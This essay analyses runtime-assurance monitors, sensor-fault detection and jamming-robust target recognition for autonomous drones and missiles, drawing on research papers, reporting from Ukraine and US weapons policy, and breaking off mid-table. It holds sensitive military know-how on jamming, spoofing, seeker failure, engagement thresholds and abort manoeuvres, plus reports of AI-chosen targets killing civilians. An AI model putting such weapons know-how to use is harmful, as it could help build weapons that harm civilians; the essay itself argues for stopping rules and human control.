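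Sha and colleagues originally designed their system to let factories and armed forces replace old control software without risking a breakdown. The usual protection was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this does not help against a design error, because every copy contains it. Their system instead routes the new software's communications through a trusted safety unit, which can hold that software in a safe state. They divide the plant's states into operational states, hazardous states and mishaps, and define the safety margin as the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could insert any bugs they liked into the new control program, and control never became worse than before.

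The backup doesn't have to match the complex controller's performance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later funded a three-year programme to adapt Simplex to complex autonomous systems. According to Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, the resulting approach allows several recovery actions instead of one.

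Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the principle as separating capability from authority. A learned controller may propose any action, but the machine carries it out only while the monitor finds that the conditions for trusting the controller still hold. The monitor can block a single command, which they call shielding, or transfer control to the backup. They want monitors to draw on verified safety conditions and known failure modes rather than on a standalone confidence score.

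Control has to pass to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and needs half a second to switch controllers. It covers 10 m before it starts to brake and another 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m before it stops, so it must switch at least 50 m from an obstacle. If its distance measurement can be wrong by 15 m, it must switch at a measured distance of at least 65 m. If jamming leaves no known limit on the error, no switching distance is safe.

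Simplex therefore protects better against a faulty controller than against a blind sensor. Sha and colleagues assumed that the system could observe the plant's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that a common kind of safety filter, which limits a controller to safe commands, ordinarily guarantees safety only with full knowledge of that state and a correct model of the system. The paper also derives a limit on what versions designed for incomplete measurements can achieve. Physical damage can also change how the machine responds to commands, and the original backup may then fail too, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex*.

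Even a correct monitor can miss an error in perception. Zheng and colleagues point out that if perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a false description. They therefore want the software to pass on its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is valid, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), like the earlier Perception Simplex design, moves monitoring to the perception stage so that a safety component can check the network's output before a controller acts on it.

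### A health score for a camera

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, presented a separate monitor for driver-assistance cameras in May. From a single picture, a small network estimates which of 12 faults are present, how severe each is on a scale from 0 to 1, and which regions of the picture are unreliable. The faults include fog, glare, noise and an obstructed lens. The monitor combines the severities into a health score between 0 and 1:

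health = Π (1 − severity)^weight

The symbol Π means that the 12 terms are multiplied together, so one severe fault can lower the health score by itself, whereas an average would dilute it with 11 healthy values. An obstructed lens has a weight of 1.84 and image compression has a weight of 0.76. At a severity of 0.3, an obstructed lens alone lowers the score to 0.52, which Aher classes as critical, while compression alone lowers it to 0.76, which counts as degraded.

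Aher trained the monitor on street pictures with artificial faults of known severity. Its health estimates were off by 0.064 on average. To test whether it warned in time, Aher raised each fault's severity in steps of 0.1 and ran an object detector on the same pictures. A health score below 0.8 counted as a warning, and a 20% drop in the detector's accuracy score counted as failure.

Seven of the 12 faults made the detector fail, and each time the monitor's warning came before the failure, by 0.47 severity units on average. The detector's own confidence fell along with its accuracy but gave no early warning. A distance score based on clean pictures also gave early warning, but by only 0.19 units.

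This is good evidence that a separate component can register a gradual fault before the detector's confidence falls. But the lead is measured in severity, so the warning time depends on how quickly the fault worsens. Fog that thickens over several minutes would give the system time to react, while a laser that saturates the sensor within one frame would give it none.

A monitor can also warn too early. For compression, the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, although the detector did not fail until at least 0.9. It also warned about the five faults that never made the detector fail. A vehicle that stopped using its camera at every warning would discard many usable pictures, so a health score is better suited to triggering extra checks than to switching off the network.

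Without further training, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow in real photographs with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Its list of faults does not include jamming, dead pixels or thermal artefacts, all of which matter for an infrared seeker. It also examines each frame separately, so it cannot use the history of a fault. Aher describes it as one input to a larger safety system rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

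### Reducing the weight of a bad sensor

A system with several sensors can reduce the influence of a damaged one instead of accepting or rejecting the whole output. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a simulated car with a camera and a lidar. For each sensor, a network estimates how unreliable each region of the data is, which it learned from artificial faults of known location and severity. The system then suppresses unreliable regions and shifts weight from one sensor to the other.

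In August 2026, the researchers compared it with TransFuser, which combines the same two sensors without estimating their reliability. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each traffic violation or collision.

| Corrupted sensor | TransFuser | Variance-guided fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
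| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The new system scored higher in every condition, but the exact gains are uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points.

A total loss of the camera signal raised the estimate of unreliability to 37.5 times its normal value, and a total loss of lidar raised it to 57.9 times, but a mild colour shift raised it to only 1.1 times. Tao and colleagues suspect that their network's features hardly respond to colour shifts, and suggest adding a small detector that works on the raw image. They have not tested whether such shifts harm the driving.

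The system divides its trust between the camera and the lidar in shares that always add up to 1, so the shares alone cannot show that both sensors are unusable. The softmax function has a similar weakness because it lacks a "none of these" option. When the researchers degraded both sensors, the lidar's share fell sharply while the camera's continued to grow. The uncertainty of the planned path, a separate output, can still indicate a combined fault. But when a signal disappears completely, the system can no longer determine which regions to rely on, and Tao and colleagues recommend using an external health signal or a fallback policy. Because their own system estimates reliability internally, this recommendation is significant support for a separate monitor.

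Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026), in *UP-Fuse*, address camera faults in a system that labels every point of a lidar scan, for example as road, car or pedestrian. A small network estimates how far a fault has shifted the camera's features from those of a clean picture. From this shift d, the system computes

uncertainty = 1 − e^(−d)

and multiplies the camera features by 1 minus the uncertainty before adding them to the lidar features. A shift of 0.1 leaves 90% of the camera's contribution, and a shift of 3 leaves 5%.

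In the February 2026 results, UP-Fuse scored 80.7 out of 100 for quality with both sensors and 73.7 when the camera failed completely. A version built for lidar alone scored 74.9, 1.2 points higher than UP-Fuse with a failed camera. Under the same failure, three rival systems scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own lidar-only versions, although the researchers had trained them with the same simulated camera failures. When the researchers trained all the systems on daytime scenes and tested them at night, UP-Fuse matched its lidar-only version, while the rivals scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below theirs.

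UP-Fuse has no equivalent protection against a bad lidar, whose features always enter the sum at full weight. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model severe lidar corruption, such as missing or false returns. The system also uses lidar distances to match the camera picture to the scan, so jamming the lidar could misplace the information from a working camera.

### Objections and replies

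All three of these designs estimate reliability with neural networks, so the monitor may make the same kind of error it is meant to catch. An unfamiliar kind of jamming could produce a confident "healthy" from the monitor, just as it could produce a confident "tank" from the perception system. Defenders can reply that the monitor has a narrower task and that its training data are easier to make, since a designer who adds an artificial fault to a picture knows exactly how severe it is. This helps with foreseeable faults but not with interference that nobody simulated.

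A better reply is to add measurements that involve no learning, such as contrast range, noise level or amplifier gain. These should catch a sudden loss of signal whatever its cause. Learned monitors would then handle faults that simple measurements easily miss, such as a smear on the lens when the picture is otherwise sharp.

Neither a health check nor a tracker's lock can establish that a strong signal is genuine. The main safeguard is a cross-sensor check, because a decoy with the right heat may have the wrong radar echo. An enemy can still defeat this check by imitating the target for both sensors at once, but that is harder. A second sensor adds weight and cost, and a small drone may have room only for a camera. Such a drone can check whether the target appears to move as a real vehicle could, but a decoy that moves plausibly will pass this check.

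### When monitors fail together

Adding monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if their failures are independent. If both miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share p and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

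share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent monitors.

Adding monitors does not solve the problem if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose no monitor can detect 5% of all faults, and each monitor independently misses another 5%. One monitor then misses 10% of faults, two together miss 5.3%, and three miss 5.0%. If all their misses were independent, two monitors would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%.

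Shared equipment can cause shared blind spots. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that drawing the monitor and the backup as separate boxes does not make them independent. A safety case must examine the sensors, power supply, processors, memory and communication links that they have in common. Two networks that process the same camera picture are especially likely to fail together, even more so if they were trained on the same simulated faults. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, which have fewer weaknesses in common, though fog can still impair a camera and a lidar at the same time.

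Testing two monitors separately cannot show whether they miss the same faults. Engineers have to expose both monitors to the same faults and count how many get past both. In a test with 1,000 faults and two monitors that each miss 10%, about 10 faults should get past both if the misses are independent, and 100 if the monitors miss exactly the same faults.

Such a count is useful for faults caused by weather and worn-out parts, but an enemy does not choose interference at random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that existing guarantees treat a monitor's measurement errors as either absent or random, and that deliberate corruption turns the monitor's failure "from a rate into a discontinuity". Two monitors might jointly miss only 1% of the faults in a test, but an enemy who finds one signal that passes both can send it every time.

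## The view that the model should be trained to keep working through jamming

Many engineers and armed forces would rather have a network that can still find the target in jammed sensor data than a monitor that can only detect the damage. They train the network on jammed or corrupted data so that it learns to use whatever part of the signal survives. In their view, the jammer has succeeded if it makes a weapon break off its attack.

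### What jamming does to drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine created much of the demand for such systems, but much of the jamming there does not affect the sensor that the network uses. Jamming the control link cuts the pilot off from the drone, and jamming satellite navigation deprives the drone of position data, but neither harms the drone's camera picture. Only jamming or blinding the seeker, for example with a laser, ruins the data the network uses to recognise the target. News reports often call all of this "jamming" without saying which signal was lost.

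Link jamming is the main reason these drones have onboard recognition. As Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) explains, the drone locks onto the image of a target in its camera and keeps flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, though people in the industry said the software often still needed improvement. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), onboard recognition also helps when there is no jamming, because the Hornet, an American-made drone with a satellite link, can lose its connection in a steep dive.

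*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes. BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) confirmed footage of at least 14 attacks on supply vehicles from one week in May. It is hard to establish how much the networks contributed to such attacks. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet's manufacturer declined to comment on its piloting system.

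Cameras can also replace satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones that navigate by comparing the terrain with stored images, and some Ukrainian drones do the same. This method works only when the drone's camera can see the ground. Weather can stop other missions too. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian crew abandoned a flight of the German HX-2 drone when the pilot had trouble navigating under an overcast sky, then hit a truck on a later flight in better weather.

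The crew's commander called the HX-2 vulnerable to electronic warfare, which could refer to its link, its navigation or both. A Russian artillery officer's claim that jamming suppresses the Hornet, reported in Российская газета's *Российские военные нашли способ борьбы с американскими украинскими дронами "Хорнет"* (2026), is just as ambiguous. The same article describes the drone as resistant to jamming and able to fly without a link. Both could be true, since a jammer may cut the link without stopping the attack.

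Published hit rates suggest that onboard guidance helps a great deal, but many come from people with a stake in the result. In 2024, a Ukrainian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor put the usual hit rate of small piloted drones at 30% to 50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots. The official blamed mainly jamming and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the drones do not always hit a precise point on the target.

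Company claims are similar. The president of Shield AI, an American software maker, claims a hit rate of at least 75% in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026). Helsing did not answer DW's question about the hit rate of its HX-2 drone, but a sergeant said the company's older HF-1 had hit more than half its targets in his sector. According to a *Forbes* report relayed by Euromaidan Press (2025), developers claim 80%, but a Ukrainian unit commander called his own tests inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background.

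All these rates mix the effects of link jamming, weather, pilot skill and recognition. They are good evidence that a drone benefits from guidance that keeps working when the link to its pilot is lost, but weak evidence that a network can recognise a target through a jammed sensor.

Recognition systems also need constant updating, because the enemy changes what they have to recognise. Чаппл, in *Камуфляж «зебри»*, describes how Russia tries to confuse Ukrainian drones with zebra-striped camouflage, which can make a drone less effective if its database lacks the pattern.

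### Recognising aircraft through radar jamming

*JointHRRP-Net*, from May 2026, tests recognition when the sensor itself is jammed. Its input is a range profile, a row of numbers that gives the strength of the radar echo at each distance, so an aircraft appears as a short pattern of peaks. The simulated jammers alter the radar's own pulse, for example by cutting it up and rearranging the pieces, and then send it out. This creates false peaks that overlap with those of the aircraft.

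The network splits the profile's features into a target part and a jamming part. In each feature channel, it gives each part a weight according to how closely that part varies with the sum of the two:

weight of part = covariance(part, sum) ÷ variance(sum)

The network keeps each weight between 0 and 1. If the target and jamming parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The target part therefore gets less weight in channels where jamming dominates. One classifier then identifies the aircraft from the target part, and another identifies the types of jamming from the jamming part.

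Across all test conditions, the network identified aircraft from among 12 types with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best of five rival networks. Accuracy fell to 89.4% without the separation step and to 83.4% without the layer that relates distant parts of the profile to one another, so that layer mattered more than the separation. In the hardest test, with noise and jamming each at ten times the signal, the network was 76% accurate, against 8% for random guessing.

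Supporters often argue that learned systems can extract a target from signals in which older methods find nothing. This experiment cannot establish that, because it compared the model only with other neural networks. The signal also stood out more from the noise than the ratio suggests, because the ratio compares total energies over the profile. Suppose the target's energy is spread evenly over ten cells of a 1,000-cell profile, and noise with ten times as much total energy is spread evenly over all 1,000. Each of those ten cells then contains ten times as much energy from the target as from the noise.

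At that ratio, the conventional radar in the earlier example detected a target in a single cell 15% of the time. With ten independent cells and no jamming, it would make a detection in at least one of them about 80% of the time. The network's advantage may therefore be more in identifying an aircraft's type and ignoring the false peaks than in finding the aircraft.

Most of the data were simulated. The 76% figure comes from simulated echoes from 12 aircraft types. A second dataset contained measured echoes, but from only three types, and the network's 96.3% on it was just one percentage point higher than the best competing method's result. All the jamming was simulated, and the same four types of jamming appeared in training and testing.

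The network named the exact combination of the four jamming types, out of 15 possible ones, in 92% of profiles. Every profile contained an aircraft and at least one type of jamming, so the test did not measure how often the network would report jamming in a clean profile or name an aircraft when only jamming was present.

In a separate open-set test, the researchers treated nine aircraft types as known and three as unknown. They added OpenMax, which rejects an input if its features lie too far from those of the known types. It accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft, and it rated a random unknown aircraft as more unusual than a random known one in 90.5% of pairings. If both figures come from the same score, OpenMax must also have accepted at least 9% of the unknown aircraft. This is still a useful result under heavy jamming, but it does not show how the method handles unfamiliar jamming.

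### Repairing features and training on damaged data

Research on self-driving cars pursues the same goal with cameras and lidar. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, made an existing detector more robust without retraining it. Small additional networks correct each sensor's features before the detector combines them:

repaired features = original features + γ × correction

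The factor γ starts at zero, so the detector at first works exactly as before. Training then changes only γ and the added networks. In September 2026, the researchers reported results for 20 kinds of corruption at five severities. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Condition | Original detector | With repair |
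|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Average of 20 corruptions | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The repair added only 3.5 milliseconds per frame and helped most in bad weather. RoboFusion-L, which other researchers designed for robustness from the start, still averaged higher under corruption, at 81.7.

Repair works only if the sensor still delivers some data. With another detector and dataset, the score after a complete loss of lidar data was about 42 with or without the added networks. Crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up pulses from other lidars, is probably the closest of these tests to jamming. It cut that detector's score from 71.2 to 10.8, and repair raised it only to 16.3.

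The same added networks could also warn of a damaged picture. Their camera corrections were about 4% as large as the features on clean pictures, but 16% to 19% as large on noisy ones, so a system could treat an unusually large correction as a sign of damage. Thai and colleagues did not test this.

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. For their October results, they paired every clean lidar frame with a copy corrupted by missing or extra points, noise, clutter, rain or snow. They then measured how much the corruption changed the output of seven existing detectors, and trained new detectors on the least affected frames first.

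Average precision on corrupted data rose in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object type, and by 4.0 points on average across all 12. For cars in one dataset, a detector called PointRCNN improved from 61.0 to 64.4, still far below the 80.0 that the new version reached on clean data. Retraining the original network on the same mixture gave 64.7 without the special order and 67.1 with it. Han and colleagues gave up some of this accuracy for a smaller network that needed 54% less memory and 20% less time per frame, which would matter on a drone.

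The training helped least where the lidar returned little information. In the second dataset, PointRCNN's score for cars under corruption rose by 15 points within 30 m, but by only 0.02 points beyond 50 m. The training can also reduce accuracy in good conditions. Another detector gained 0.8 points for pedestrians on corrupted data but lost 6.1 on clean data. Training and testing used the same six artificial corruptions at a single severity, so the results may not carry over to real weather, let alone to an enemy's jammer.

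### The cheap jammer and the wrong answers

The strongest objection to stopping is that a cheap jammer could defeat any weapon that aborts when jammed. The enemy would only have to set off the weapon's jamming alarm, which may take much less power than ruining its recognition. *JointHRRP-Net* tested a range of jamming strengths and reports accuracy still close to 90% with jamming ten times as strong as the signal, so most aborted attacks would have had the right target.

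Jammers are already widespread. The Christian Science Monitor reports that they spread from the most valuable equipment to trenches and ordinary vehicles. Euromaidan Press relays an estimate that jamming brought down at least half of small piloted drones before they reached their targets. Many of those drones could not continue without their pilot, and a seeker that stopped tracking at every alarm would have a similar weakness.

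Critics of this view reply that a model can be robust to known jamming without indicating which of its answers are wrong, and about one in four answers was wrong in the hardest test. Naming the type of jamming does not solve this problem, because the model can be right or wrong under the same jamming. *JointHRRP-Net* does not report whether the network's confidence was lower when its identification was wrong. Average precision is higher when a detector ranks correct detections above false ones, but it does not measure how often a detection with 97% confidence is wrong.

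Supporters can point out that a seeker can take more than one look at a target. If each look were right 76% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five looks would be right about 91% of the time. But the same jamming and viewing angle could produce the same error in all five looks. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious an error is, since confusing two enemy fighters lowers it as much as confusing a fighter with an airliner.

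In many systems now used in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, so a person can catch a wrong identification. That safeguard disappears if the weapon searches for its own target. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without a human decision.

Russia may already use such weapons. According to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the drone's final target. They found a computing module with readable object-recognition code in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). The code is evidence that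 the drone could recognize objects on board, but it does not show that a recognition error caused the crash.

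## The view that a weapon must stop when its perception is in doubt

People who hold this view think hitting the wrong target is much worse than missing one. If a weapon can no longer identify what it is aiming at, they want it to break off the attack or ask a person. They have strong arguments from the law of war, and US military policy already contains a limited version of the rule. The harder problems are how much doubt should stop an attack and what an armed machine in flight should do instead.

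### Doubt in the law of war

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) sets out two principles that any weapon has to satisfy. Distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

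The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

That last duty is hard to apply to a seeker that outputs "tank, 97%" on a frame of noise, because the people responsible are far away and nothing in the weapon shows them the error. They can still ask before launch how the weapon behaves when its sensor fails. *Known Unknowns*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in 2021, argues that armed forces can foresee that data problems will cause accidents, even though they cannot predict any particular one, because battlefields vary more than any set of training data. On this reasoning, a commander who launches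 a weapon without a stopping rule can hardly call the resulting accident unforeseeable.

Amoroso and colleagues want a person to act as the fail-safe because a person would not make certain mistakes that AI systems make. Their examples are pictures that an attacker has altered so slightly that people barely notice. These changes have led networks to label a school bus an ostrich and a turtle a rifle. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit.

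When a jammed sensor returns only noise, neither the weapon nor its operator can identify the target, but the operator will see that there is nothing to identify and can call off the attack. If the enemy also jams the radio link, the operator can't do that. A weapon that may lose its link therefore needs its own rule for when to stop.

### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for training, doctrine and procedures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against enemies who take realistic countermeasures, be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, and complete an attack within the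 time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot complete the attack within those limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

The Department of Defense's 2012 version limited time but not area, and its requirement to work against adaptive enemies did not mention countermeasures. But its list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), does include jamming, spoofing and decoys. The new text is weaker in one respect, as Scharre (2023) points out in an annotated version for the Washington think tank CNAS. The old measures had to "ensure" the required properties, whereas the new ones only have to provide sufficient confidence in them.

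The rule on ending an attack does not mention the weapon's perception. A seeker that attacks the wrong object within the permitted area and time has still met the limits on both. But the directive also refers to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Under this wording, a commander could set a minimum signal quality for the sensor, such as a contrast range or a noise level. If the signal fell below that minimum, the weapon would have to stop or request operator input, and without a working link it could only stop.

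Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the original policy. A critic writing for the legal website Just Security in July 2026 thinks the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The critic argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces use them. Jamming makes these categories harder to tell apart, because a weapon can take off under an operator's supervision and lose it halfway to its target.

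CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published its criticism in late July. A US Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

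### How sure a weapon should be

The directive sets no minimum probability that the target is the right one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate such a minimum. Let G be the gain from hitting the right target, C the cost of hitting a wrong one, and p the true probability that the target is right. If breaking off counts as zero, then

expected value of firing = p × G − (1 − p) × C

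Firing is worthwhile only if this value is above zero, which requires

p > C ÷ (C + G)

Suppose the harm of a wrong hit (C = 19) is 19 times the benefit of a right hit (G = 1). The engagement threshold is then 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. If a seeker reports 97% confidence and is right 97% of the time, the expected value of firing is 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = +0.40. Under jamming, the same seeker may still report 97% but be right only 60% of the time, and the expected value falls to 0.60 − 0.40 × 19 = −7.0. The guidance system receives the same number in both cases, so it attacks in both.

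A few such attacks can cancel the benefit of all the others. If 5% of attacks happen under this kind of jamming and the confidence is accurate in the rest, the average value is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × (−7.0) = +0.03. Once the jammed share exceeds 5.4%, the weapon does more harm than good, even though every attack passed the 95% threshold.

G measures how much better it is to hit the right target than to hold fire, so it grows when holding fire is dangerous. If a gun is defending a ship against a missile, and letting the missile through would be as bad as shooting down the wrong object, C equals G and the threshold is only 50%. Amoroso and colleagues note that there is little objection to purely defensive systems that shoot at objects rather than people, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, and this lower threshold helps to explain why.

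A lawyer can object to the formula itself, because it treats a civilian's death as a harm that a large enough military gain can outweigh. The principle of distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain. The threshold is therefore best used as a minimum for firing, and a weapon that meets it still has to satisfy the law.

### Limits on area and time

The true probability that a detection is correct also depends on where the weapon searches. Suppose a network recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. In an area with one tank and 20 civilian vehicles, it produces on average 0.9 correct detections and 0.02 false ones, so about 98% of its detections are correct. On the edge of a city, with one tank and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it produces on average 0.9 correct detections and 2 false ones, so only about 31% are correct, even though the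 network's confidence could be 97% in both places.

A limit on area can therefore protect civilians even if the weapon's confidence stays high when its perception is wrong. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its use. It also wants people to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues add that an attack on the AI can suddenly make a predictable system unpredictable, so a weapon could meet this last standard when it is approved and fail it in use.

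Time limits matter because information about a target goes out of date. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s can be anywhere within 100 m of its last known position after ten seconds, and within 600 m after a minute. Between those two times, the area it could be in grows 36-fold, and the number of other vehicles that a network could mistake for it grows, on average, by the same factor.

Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a human-drawn map. According to *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, the drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range in January 2026, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had started the mission and set its limits, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The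 radio link worked throughout, so the flight did not test how the drone would behave with its link jammed.

The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a demonstration at Karlskoga. The other test also took place there, but Scaleout names a different aircraft, so it may be describing another flight. When this drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps searching. It stores the time and confidence of the last detection and uses them to decide whether to continue. As soon as a new detection exceeds a confidence threshold, the drone steers towards it. Heavy fog made detection harder, but according to Scaleout the drone kept up a stable pursuit through gaps in detection.

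It is sensible for a weapon to fly on when its target disappears behind a tree for two seconds, but after a minute of fog or jamming, its next confident detection may be a different vehicle. A designer could reduce this risk by narrowing the search to places the target could have reached and ending it after a fixed time.

Area limits protect civilians only if planners choose an area without civilians in it. NTB reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the Russian military programmed only a rough destination for the Zaporizhzhia attack, and that AI able to recognise objects such as propane tanks took over on arrival. The destination, a petrol station, was small, but debris still killed people nearby.

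In a test near Bakhmut, ten Ukrainian drones searched for their own targets with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to a *New Scientist* report cited in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Drones can follow such an order without telling one target from another, so civilians are safe only if they are outside the area.

A weapon also needs an accurate position to stay inside a boundary. If spoofing makes a drone's calculated position wrong by 500 m, the area it searches shifts by the same distance. If the permitted area is a square 1 km wide and the shift is parallel to one side, half of the ground the drone searches lies outside the real boundary. A planner can allow for such errors by shrinking the area. If the position could be wrong by up to 200 m in any direction, the square has to shrink to 600 m across, which removes 64%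 of its area. If the possible error has no known limit, the weapon has to stop as soon as its navigation raises an alarm.

### What to do instead of attacking

A weapon that breaks off still needs a safe state, and every candidate is dangerous in some circumstances.

| Safe state | Where it suits | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A gun or launcher on the ground | A real attack is coming and there is no other defence |
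| Return | A reusable drone with enough battery | Its navigation is also jammed, or it lands armed among its own troops |
| Loiter | Fog or jamming that may soon pass | The battery runs out, or the enemy shoots the drone down over a town |
| Disarm | A weapon too close to its target to turn away | The falling body can still kill, and an unexploded warhead may remain |
| Crash in a chosen area | A missile with enough range to get there | People have moved into the area since planners chose it |

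Near the end of its flight, the British-French cruise missile Storm Shadow compares the picture from its infrared camera with stored information about the target. If it cannot find the target and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners selected in advance. Because the missile searches for one particular scene, a poor match can signal a perception problem that a classifier's confidence may not reveal.

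A missile's speed and agility determine how late it can turn away. Suppose it flies at 250 m/s, can accelerate sideways at 49 m/s², or five times gravity, and must miss a building by 100 m. The turn takes √(2 × 100 ÷ 49) = 2.0 seconds, so it has to begin about 500 m before the building. If a laser blinds the seeker later than that, the missile can only disarm its warhead. It would still be dangerous, because a 1,000 kg missile at that speed carries as much kinetic energy as about 7.5 kg of TNT, before counting leftover fuel.

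Loitering gives a drone time for a second look. Suppose a correct attack is worth 1 and a mistaken one −19. If the true probability that the object is a target is 90%, attacking at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0. Suppose the drone instead circles and examines the object from another side, and this second look classifies both targets and other objects correctly 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first look's. Attacking only if the second look confirms the target has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 19 = +0.62, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The second look doesn't help if the same jamming causes the same mistake in both.

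Returning, loitering over one place and crashing in a chosen area all require navigation. The enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the seeker, so the jamming that triggers a safe state can also prevent the weapon from reaching it. An inertial system, which calculates position from the weapon's own movements, is immune to radio jamming, but its errors grow with time. A designer therefore needs an ordered list of safe states instead of a single one. A drone might loiter while it has spare battery, then return if its position estimate is accurate enough, and otherwise disarm and come down inside the area where it was allowed to attack.

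### Whether a cheap jammer defeats the rule

If every jammed weapon stops, a cheap jammer can protect any target. The rule may still be worth adopting, depending on which attacks it stops. The following invented figures compare three policies over 100 sorties (flights) into a jammed area. In sorties with neither a right nor a wrong hit, the weapon breaks off or hits nothing important.

| Policy | Right hits | Wrong hits | Wrong hits per right hit | Sorties per right hit |
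|---|---|---|---|---|
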